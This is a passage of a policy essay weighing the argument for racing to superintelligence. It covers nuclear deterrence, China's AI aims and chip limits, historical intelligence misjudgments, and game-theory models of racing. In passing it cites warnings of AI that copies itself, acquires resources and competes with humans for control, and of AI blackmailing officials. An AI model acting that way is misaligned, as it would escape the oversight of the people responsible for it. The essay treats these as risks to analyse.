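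A main dispute is how much time superintelligence would save a state in building new military forces. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that it would save enough for the first state to dominate. An AI might produce a brilliant plan for a swarm of drones, he argues, but people with conflicting interests, who keep information from one another, would still have to agree on thousands of details of production, training and command. He suspects that the greatest military gains will go to whoever uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, and that this will depend more on government and society than on the AI.

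### Would nuclear deterrence fail?

Fearon mainly argues that even an enormous advantage in drones and factories would not let a country conquer a nuclear power. Before 1945, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. With nuclear weapons, it can destroy the cities first. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. A conflict between nuclear powers over something vital is like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more.

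In an interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and former White House official Nikita Lalwani discussed three ways some theorists think AI could break this arrangement. A state might find and destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the systems that command them, or build a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation.

To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to find every submarine, truck-mounted missile and bomber, and destroy them all at about the same moment. A Lawfare reply to Aschenbrenner describes the submarines as small metal tubes scattered through a vast ocean, hundreds of feet down. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is only 37 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent per launcher,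 the chance that at least one survives is almost 10 per cent.

Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse such an attack, so no leader could know the true odds of success. The defender can lower those odds with decoys or by hiding more weapons. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships cannot follow. Fearon also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the readings of so many sensors may be more than any computer can do.

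AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* is less confident. It agrees that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today, because attackers do not know where all the launchers are and their missiles are not fast and precise enough to destroy silos in time. But it argues that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes the middle view that a large technological lead could make such a strike possible but too uncertain to be worth the risk.

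**Missile defence.** A perfect shield would have to stop weapons that change course unpredictably, such as hypersonic missiles, and tell them apart from cheap decoys. Fearon points out that a state facing such a shield could instead deliver its bombs in underwater drones released near a port, or smuggle them in advance along drug-trafficking routes. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

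Fearon treats a disarming strike and a perfect defence as alternatives, but an attacker could combine an imperfect strike with an imperfect defence. If a strike destroyed 95 of 100 missiles and a shield stopped four of the remaining five, one would get through. One missile can destroy a city, so that might still deter most governments, but the attacker would be much closer to success than with either method alone.

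A cyberattack on command systems could use a single flaw in shared software to disable many weapons at once. A defender with 100 launchers would then lose the protection that comes from each having an independent chance of surviving. Fearon replies that the damage would usually be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. Nuclear states can also disconnect these systems more thoroughly from outside networks and use codes printed on paper. Some orders have to travel by radio, however, and Fearon merely expects that engineers could secure those links.

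People may be the weakest part of a nuclear deterrent. Fearon admits he has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail officers or a country's leaders, though he thinks nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser worries. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a subtler approach, in which the attacker leaves its rival's missiles intact, takes power in steps too small to justify nuclear war, and persuades the rival's leaders not to retaliate.

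Fearon says such scenarios have no natural limit, because if we assume an AI can do anything physics allows, we can always invent a threat that defeats the last defence. He therefore looks for things that even a superintelligence could not do. For example, it could not predict which way an army will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private, because it would not have the information.

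The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, by contrast, takes seriously the possibility of a "wonder weapon" that could override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. Failing to imagine such a weapon does not prove that none exists. But the attacker's task is much harder than the defender's, because the attacker must be nearly certain of success, while the defender needs only a reasonable chance that a few bombs will get through.

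The larger weakness in Fearon's case is that countermeasures may take too long. Hiding new weapons, moving submarines and rebuilding command networks can take years, and a state has to notice the danger before it starts any of this work. If AI gave a rival ten years of military progress in one, the defender might know what to do but not have time to do it. Nuclear powers that want to be safe from such a leap therefore have to build their countermeasures before it happens. Those that already have varied, well-hidden forces are in a much better position than those with a few missiles in known places.

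Fearon also concedes that the first state to exploit AI could gain a large advantage over countries without nuclear weapons, and that it might take territory a nuclear rival does not consider vital. His example is China using AI-improved targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A state that could find every weakness in its own software while shutting down its enemy's communications could gain a great deal from conventional operations, at least for a while.

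### The first project as a world government

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes what could happen if nothing stopped the leading project. The people in charge of the first AGI project would choose the rules that its AI follows, and would probably make the final decision when those rules were unclear or needed changing. After a large enough intelligence explosion, they would control systems that could automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project would then be a de facto world government, and other countries would regain power only if the people in charge chose to give it back.

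According to Forethought, whether the first state to build superintelligence would dominate the others depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts, and how far the project can go without outside help. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become dominant, because its own government could take control of it. A government project would be harder to stop, but other countries could still threaten war, or refuse to supply essential parts for making chips, unless the leader shared its models. A project run jointly by several governments would be even harder to resist, since it could include the countries that make the chips.

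The note is labeled a work in progress, and it lists the leader's possible feats without explaining how the leader would accomplish them. Fearon considers one of them, to "bloodlessly disarm all other military powers", close to impossible. Still, Forethought identifies a source of power that the debate about missiles can obscure. A leader that used sabotage or persuasion to stop others from building superintelligence could keep its advantage indefinitely without invading anyone.

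### What would make the premise true or false

For the leader to dominate other nuclear powers, AI progress would have to keep accelerating, not only in coding and mathematics but also in skills that matter for war. The leader would have to keep rivals away from its models and do without any chip supplier that opposed it. It would also have to turn designs into working weapons faster than rivals could respond. Finally, it would have to be confident enough of disarming them to risk its own cities, or find a way to make them give in without a fight.

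Some evidence about whether the first state to build superintelligence would dominate the others would appear in advance. A leap in AI ability would be much more likely if each new point on the capabilities index raised research productivity by well over 15 per cent for several generations of models, while the supply of chips hardly grew. A decisive lead would also be much more likely if factories began producing AI-designed weapons within weeks of the design. The premise would look weaker if followers kept reaching each level of ability a few months after the leader and the leader's pace stopped rising, or if AI became superhuman at research while armies struggled to use it. The premise would be false, at least for the great powers, if they could keep enough nuclear weapons safe throughout.

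Nobody has shown that the first state to build superintelligence would be likely to dominate all the others, but the evidence does not rule it out. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that this state could dominate many countries that have no nuclear weapons and no powerful ally. That gives a state such as the United States, which has nuclear weapons and allies to protect, much more reason to fear for Taiwan and for its own influence abroad than for its independence.

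## Is China racing to superintelligence, and how reliable are such fears?

The racing argument's second premise is that the rival is trying to be first and might succeed. Whether this is true of China depends on its ability and on the motives of at least two groups. Communist Party leaders decide what the Chinese state pays for, while companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek decide which models to train. The leaders might care little about superintelligence while the companies pursue it, or both might want it but lack the chips.

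### What China's leaders want

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan 2026). He argues that they see AI as a general-purpose technology for improving factories, hospitals, schools and government services. He sees several races rather than a single race to AGI: to make models cheaper to run, to get people at home and abroad to use them, and to put AI into robots, cars and other machines. Robotics is a key target of China's new $138 billion national venture fund.

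In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued an "AI Plus" plan that aims for the adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet both targets with models well behind the best American ones.

In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) describes Chinese officials as intent on domestic uses of AI that they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy. Officials with that priority have reason to be wary of a system that nobody can steer, though they might badly want one that obeyed them.

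Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke looked for a Chinese national AGI project and found no sign of one. They reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, and that the leadership had not made it a national target. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), which concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The story could be true even if only Americans told it, because a government that was racing would have little reason to announce it.

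Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, deny that a race is under way. Even a secret race should leave traces, and Rendall and colleagues add that neither the United States nor China shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The two papers share two authors, so they should count as one judgement. That judgement is reasonable, since Chinese labs publish many of their best models for anyone to download. But China is becoming more guarded. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, for security reasons.

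The best evidence on the other side is money and Chinese leaders' public statements. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators often render the phrase as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover an ordinary chatbot. An American who reads only the first translation will think China has a national AGI goal, which may not be true.

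Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ* ("Xi Jinping", 2026), a Greek summary of New York Times reporting, cites economists' estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. In 2025, the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more. American private investment in AI reached $285 billion that year alone. When Xi visited a technology park near Beijing in February 2026, he praised China's ability to concentrate its resources on major undertakings. The city gives the park's hundreds of companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars, and the park's exhibits include chips for nuclear missiles. But according to the same reporting, Chinese leaders put practical applications ahead of AGI.

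The state is also building computing capacity on a national scale. In 2022, under its "East Data, West Computing" programme, it approved eight national hubs to move data processing from the crowded east to regions with cheaper power. The hubs serve banks and video sites as well as AI developers, but officials could shift capacity to a national AGI project if they started one.

Chinese officials have thought about AI that escapes human control. In 2025, the country's internet regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Xi said in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control. In September, state security minister Chen Yixin described AI as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. Chen's language is as combative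 as Washington's, but the Trump administration's policies show that a country can compete over AI without racing to build superintelligence.

An essay in American Affairs considers Beijing's desire to lead the world in AI "beyond dispute", but finds that the Chinese measure success differently from Americans. If Ding and Dafoe are right that general-purpose technologies add to military power by spreading through industry, the Chinese approach could still threaten the United States. An American crash programme to build superintelligence would be a poor response to that threat, because it would do little to spread AI through American industries such as shipbuilding.

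All of this describes current policy, which can change quickly. Chinese leaders who doubted in 2025 that AGI was close may change their minds after seeing the American models of 2026.

### What Chinese companies want

Several Chinese companies say openly that they want AGI or more. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was artificial superintelligence. In his roadmap, AI first learns from people by absorbing what they have written, then assists them by using tools and acting on its own in the digital and physical worlds. In the third and last stage, which Wu called "self-iteration", AI gathers its own data from the physical world, improves itself and surpasses people. This is close to the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner describes, though Wu presented it as a business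 opportunity and said nothing about dominating other countries.

DeepSeek wants to be a "driving force" in developing AGI and hopes to at least double the size of every department, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*, published in June 2026. Another start-up, Zhipu, plans to spend the proceeds of a stock market listing on pursuing AGI. Chinese and American companies alike have an incentive to announce grand goals when they need investors. But American labs were sincere when they announced such goals on modest budgets in the past.

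Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025 that the real race to AGI was among American companies. That now looks too narrow, because some Chinese companies have joined the race and are competing with one another as well as with the Americans. Engineers at DeepSeek don't need an order from Xi to work towards AGI. If a Chinese company came close, the party could take control of the work, just as Washington could with an American lab. The lack of a Chinese state project today is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the racing argument, since the companies' ability to reach AGI matters more.

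### How far behind is China?

The gap between American and Chinese models looks tiny or large depending on how one measures it. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, says Chinese models have come within about 3 per cent of their American rivals, the smallest gap on record. Chan testified in April that the best Chinese models lag by "several months or more". These claims can both be true, since if the best models' scores rise by 5 per cent a year, a model that is 3 per cent behind is also about seven months behind.

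Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported in 2025 that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Its figures came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into chess-style ratings. The leading models then had ratings of nearly 1,400, so a gap of 1.7 per cent was about 23 points, which means the higher-rated model should win about 53 votes in 100. People chatting with the two models could hardly tell them apart, but this doesn't show that the models were equally good at research, because most visitors don't ask questions hard enough to reveal a difference.

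The research group Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to measure how long Chinese developers took to match each American level of capability. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the delay averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. This is the more useful measure for the racing argument, in which a lead of months could be decisive. However, it excludes models that either side has not released, and a lab can make its model look better by training it for the tests.

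Chinese AI leaders have been cautious about their chances of overtaking the US. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that a Chinese company had a less than 20 per cent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Zhipu's Tang Jie warned that the gap might be widening, although his company was raising money in Hong Kong that week and he had a reason to sound more confident. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, was more hopeful and thought China could catch up within the same period.

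China's main obstacle is a shortage of computing power. Speakers at the same conference estimated that American computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger than China's. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Chan compares this with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. To compensate, Chinese labs get more out of each chip by building models that use only a few of their parts for each word, and by storing the models' numbers less precisely to save memory.

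Chinese labs also copy stronger models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese labs of large-scale distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. Chan considers these campaigns serious but doesn't think they explain all of China's progress, since Chinese researchers publish real innovations that American colleagues recognise. Distillation can help a lab catch up but cannot by itself put it ahead, because it requires a better model to copy. Stealing a finished model would let a lab catch up immediately, if it had the chips to run it.

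Chan says China does have something like a Manhattan Project, but for semiconductors. Chinese suppliers had almost 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90 per cent before 2023. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. Individual Chinese chips remain much weaker than Nvidia's. Chinese factories cannot buy the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits, so they pass each wafer through older machines several times, which costs more and spoils more chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the newer kind of machine, but commercial use is probably years away. American decisions to sell Nvidia chips to China could relieve the shortage sooner.

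China's greatest strength is electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, over five times what Aschenbrenner thinks the largest cluster of chips might need. About 80 per cent of that was solar and wind, which usually produce well below their maximum, but China is still unlikely to run short of power before it runs short of chips.

China could therefore reach superintelligence first if it stole an American model at the right moment, if progress in the United States stalled, or if a new method needed far fewer chips. These scenarios are all conceivable, but the budgets and the chip shortage make China unlikely to win on scale alone in the next few years. Aschenbrenner's picture of China outbuilding the United States has so far been wrong about data centres, though it is right about power plants.

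### Who uses the China story, and for what

Many of the Americans who warn about a Chinese victory want particular policies from the US government. *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to win support for policies they favour, in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer by one of the four, describes many of these cases.

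The fear had a real starting point in the Chinese government's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. A year later, senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data. He warned them that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

Military suppliers used the same fear to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after he attended Trump's second inauguration, he bought a full-page ad in the Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War." Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth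 up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

Others who warn about China have also sought policy changes or invested in AI infrastructure. In 2021, a national commission chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt recommended that the Pentagon spend five times as much on AI and that the government tighten export controls on chipmaking equipment. OpenAI has argued that the United States could lose to China if AI companies cannot train on copyrighted material, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Aschenbrenner's investment fund, which invests in energy, chips and data centres, reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

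The companies and their allies have used the same story to ask for less regulation at home, more regulation of exports and larger military budgets. This range of requests suggests that the story is persuasive in Washington. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calls it an open secret there that people can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

The cases do not prove that lobbying produced the policies. The Pentagon might have asked for more money anyway, since AI was improving quickly and China's armed forces were interested in it too. Transformer also acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe in the danger. It names the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy among the groups that apparently shaped the Biden administration's fear of losing a race to AGI, and discloses that this foundation is its own main funder.

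People who benefit from fear of a Chinese race to superintelligence can still be right about it, but their interest is a reason to give their word little weight and to look for evidence from others. For China's capabilities, that evidence includes chip production, company budgets and independent tests. There is much less evidence about the leadership's intentions, so claims from people with a stake have more influence on that question than they deserve.

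People who play down the race have interests too. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and Beijing wants Washington to allow the sales. Chinese officials therefore benefit from seeming harmless when they ask for chips, while Chinese newspapers like to report that the country is catching up. A statement is more believable when it goes against the speaker's interests, as Tang's did when Tang said the gap might be growing.

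### The German bomb

Sincere people with no contract to win can also misjudge a rival. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Refugee scientists who knew their German colleagues' abilities feared that Hitler had a head start, and many joined the Manhattan Project because of that fear.

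Germany had a uranium programme, but in 1942 its leaders decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war. They kept funding research on a small reactor. The Americans achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction that December, and the Germans never did.

The Allies sent a mission called Alsos behind their advancing armies to find out how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. In November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in newly captured Strasbourg. They showed that Germany was nowhere near making a bomb. British intelligence had suspected this since early that year, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had been unwilling to rely on their assessment.

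The discovery removed the original reason for the project, yet work continued and sped up. In his 1947 book about the mission, Goudsmit recalled telling an American officer how wonderful it was that the United States would not have to use its bomb. The officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it. By then the country had spent well over a billion dollars, Japan was still fighting, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. In April 1945, Alsos removed about 1,100 tons of uranium ore from a part of Germany that Soviet troops were about to occupy.

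Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, left the project at the end of 1944. He is usually described as the only scientist who quit for reasons of conscience before the bomb was finished. In a 1985 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he wrote that he had joined only because he believed the threat of an Allied bomb could deter Germany from using one. He also recalled Groves remarking at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat asked his colleagues why they were staying, the most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

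The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, when nobody outside Germany could rule one out, so the decision to start a bomb project can be defended even though the Germans turned out to be far behind. But the later history suggests that a project begun because of a rival can be hard to stop. It soon acquires budgets, careers and new purposes, so better news about the rival may come too late to change anything.

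### The missile gap and the first Soviet bomb

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American officials and journalists began warning of a "missile gap", a coming Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles.

| Date of estimate | American intelligence estimate of the Soviet force |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Could reach 500 missiles in 1960, or 1961 at the latest |
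| February 1960 | 140 to 200 missiles by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |
| Actual number in 1961, from later evidence | 4 |

The early estimates were so high because analysts had seen almost no missiles and instead calculated how many the Soviet Union could build if it made a determined effort. Many readers took this as a forecast of what it would build. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American U-2 spy planes photographed only part of the country, and the flights ended in May 1960 when the Soviets shot one down. Without pictures of the rest, no one could rule out more missiles there.

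Institutional interests made the error worse. The US Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force, while the Army and Navy gave much lower ones. Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance to today's technology companies, which also have privileged information and a narrow interest in competition. John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, concluded within weeks of taking office that it did not exist, and new satellite photographs confirmed this later in 1961. The United States then had several dozen intercontinental missiles and was well ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles.

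American intelligence had made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb. On 20 September 1949, the CIA repeated its view that the Soviet Union might have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. The Soviets had already tested one on 29 August, and an American plane had collected radioactive dust from the explosion. President Truman announced the test on 23 September. Groves had expected the Soviets to need as long as 20 years.

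The analysts had overestimated how hard it would be for the Soviets to find uranium and run a huge industrial project. They also did not know how much the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Moscow from Los Alamos. The first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. This is the most troubling of the three cases for anyone reassured by China's chip shortage, because a rival that looks years behind can make up much of that time by stealing.

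These three cases show that analysts can err in both directions. They overestimated the Soviet missile force when they treated what a rival could build as what it would build, and they underestimated Soviet progress on the bomb when they trusted too much in their own country's superiority. Both habits also appear in the debate about China. The cases cannot show how often such fears are wrong, because there are only three and historians remember them for the size of the errors.

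### Why uncertainty is enough to keep a race going

Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China has a secret project to build superintelligence. She looks for signs of it and finds none. How far her estimate should fall depends on how easy such a project would be to hide. It should fall to about 2 per cent if the project would escape notice one time in ten, and to 11 per cent if it would escape notice half the time. If it would escape notice nine times in ten, her estimate should fall only to 18 per cent, because finding nothing is then weak evidence.

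Satellite images can show large data centres and the power lines that feed them, but not whether the chips inside are running a shopping assistant or automating AI research. Photographs therefore could not settle fears of an AI gap as they settled fears of a missile gap. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise.

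When the stakes are high, even a low estimate of the risk can seem to justify a national project. Suppose the analyst's president believes that Chinese domination would be 100 times as bad as the cost of an American project, and that the project would halve the chance of it. On these invented numbers, the project is worth its cost whenever the chance of Chinese domination without it is above 2 per cent. An intelligence agency could cut its estimate from 20 per cent to 3 per cent and the president would still go ahead. Reassuring evidence has almost no effect on such a decision, so two countries can end up racing even though neither wants to.

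The calculation wrongly treats the chance of Chinese domination as fixed. Officials in Beijing can make the same calculation about the United States, and they have more evidence to base it on, including a congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project and a White House plan for unchallenged dominance. China may not be racing now, as Rendall and colleagues argue, but it could feel forced to if Americans insist that a race is on. If the president's project led China to start its own and raised the danger from 3 per cent to 10, the United States would be less safe than before even if its project then halved the danger to 5 per cent.

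## Could both states hold back instead?

Two countries that would both rather not race could agree not to. The third premise of the racing argument is that a state cannot rely on such an agreement. Aschenbrenner's reason is that either side could break out of the treaty and reach superintelligence before the other caught up. Whether he is right depends on how much each government wants to win and how well it can see what the other is doing.

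### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Game theorists simplify the problem to two players, each of whom either holds back or races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Promises don't help, because a player who believes the other's promise still does better by racing.

In a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, each player prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one the players end up with depends on what each expects the other to do.

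Katzke and Futerman argue that people who dismiss cooperation on superintelligence tend to picture a prisoner's dilemma when the real game is a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with these payoffs to a state:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The state races | 2 | 1 |

Each cell of their own table has two numbers, one per player, and the table matches the one given here only if the first number belongs to the player who chooses the column. Game theorists normally put the row player's number first. If the table were read that way, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma. Their text makes clear that they mean a trust dilemma.

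The most contentious payoff is the 2 that Katzke and Futerman assign to a state that races while its rival holds back. That state wins the race, but they value its victory a fifth as much as mutual restraint because of the risks of attack by the rival, loss of control and a power grab at home.

A government that expects to win safely and govern well afterwards might value victory at 12. It would then do better by racing whether its rival held back (12 instead of 10) or raced (1 instead of 0), which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The third premise is therefore linked to the fifth, that the state's own lead would not endanger freedom. Someone confident about the fifth premise and about keeping superintelligence under control has good reason to expect a treaty to fail.

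### How much trust is enough?

Suppose the game is a trust dilemma and the state thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will hold back. On average, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when 10*p* > 1 + *p*, which is when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

Few governments would risk their independence on an 11 per cent chance that a rival is holding back. The threshold is so low because the payoffs make being dominated (0) only slightly worse than a race between both countries (1). That is a strange choice for Katzke and Futerman, who assume that states put survival first and that being at an adversary's mercy is among the worst things that can happen to them. They could reply that a mutual race is almost as bad, since it might end in war or in a superintelligence that nobody controls.

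If being dominated counts as −50 and the other payoffs stay the same, holding back is worth 10*p* − 50(1 − *p*), and it beats racing only if *p* is above 51/59, or about 86 per cent. The game is still a trust dilemma, but a government that thought its rival 80 per cent likely to hold back would race anyway, solely because it feared being dominated.

| Value of winning against a restrained rival | Trust needed if being dominated is worth 0 | Trust needed if being dominated is worth −50 |
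|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 86% |
| 9 | 50% | 98% |
| 12 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

However, fear of domination is a reason to race only to the extent that racing prevents domination, and a government can lose a race it has joined. If two racing countries each have an even chance of winning (worth 2) or being dominated (−50), a mutual race is worth −24 to each of them instead of 1. The trust needed to hold back then falls from 86 to about 76 per cent.

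Katzke and Futerman infer that inspections could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation. They reason that each state always needs less than certainty that the other will hold back, and that the trust needed falls as the payoff from mutual restraint rises relative to that from mutual racing. The first claim is correct for any trust dilemma. The second holds only if the other payoffs stay the same, and people who fear Chinese domination don't think they do.

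They also suggest that two governments might need little inspection if each could show the other that it was rational, since neither would have a reason to cheat. But racing is also rational for a government that expects its rival to race, so American leaders could be sure that Xi was rational and still not know whether he expected them to race.

Public promises would help somewhat, because a leader who breaks one loses credibility. But Katzke and Futerman concede that no realistic promise can outweigh the fear of losing the state. They put more hope in verification, which lets each side see whether the other is keeping its word, though it leaves the payoffs unchanged.

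### A model with a price on catastrophe

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates the payoffs from assumptions about the technology, whereas Katzke and Futerman's game takes them as given. In the 2026 model, two states each choose whether to race or pause for safety. The game ends in one of three ways for each state: it wins safely, its rival wins safely, or the winner loses control of its superintelligence and both states suffer.

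Four variables determine which choice is better:

- The *capability gap* is the front-runner's lead in chips, research and wealth.
- The *winner's advantage* runs from 0, when the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence* is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. A cost of 3 means a payoff of −3 for both states.
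- *Technological uncertainty* is meant to capture doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the equations, a higher value makes the contest depend less on capability and more on luck.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a winner who raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a winner who paused has none. They base the figure on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on that scale. The surveys are about advanced AI in general, so attributing the whole risk to racing is a big assumption.

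Suppose two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale). If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises to 82 per cent, but it risks catastrophe. If catastrophe counts as a loss of 3, racing against a pausing rival is worth about 0.33, so pausing is better. Against a racing rival, racing is worth about −0.03 and pausing −0.19, so a state that expects its rival to race will race too. These payoffs form a trust dilemma, in which pausing is the better choice only if a state thinks its rival is at least about 48 per cent likely to pause.

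Other values lead to different outcomes. Roussel and colleagues call the four possibilities "worlds":

- In *Preemption*, both states race, because catastrophe frightens them less than losing does.
- In *Trust*, both will pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both will race.
- In *Safe Harmony*, catastrophe would cost so much that both pause.
- In *Subversion*, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

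For equal states, the formulas give these boundaries:

| Assumptions | Preemption if catastrophe costs less than | Safe Harmony if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage falls to 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Uncertainty doubles to 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The Trust world lies between the two numbers in each row. Restraint is easier when the prize is smaller or when neither state can be confident of winning. Subversion appears only when one state is ahead. In one example, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, and the other assumptions are those of the first row. Both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above about 3.6. Between those values, the leader slows down and the follower does not. An American government with a comfortable lead might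 therefore be willing to pause and still be right to worry that China would keep racing.

When the winner takes everything, being dominated is worth 0, so the cost of catastrophe measures how much worse catastrophe is than domination, in units of the difference between victory and domination. The model does not establish what this value should be. Leaders who consider Chinese rule as bad as human extinction would set it at zero, and two equal states with such leaders are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both will race. Leaders who consider extinction far worse than Chinese rule are in the Trust world or in Safe Harmony.

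The result also depends on the 15 per cent risk from racing. At 5 per cent, equal states in the first row would race whenever the harm from a catastrophe was below about 2.9. The same number also sets how much speed a racer gains by neglecting safety, so changing the danger of racing also changes its advantage.

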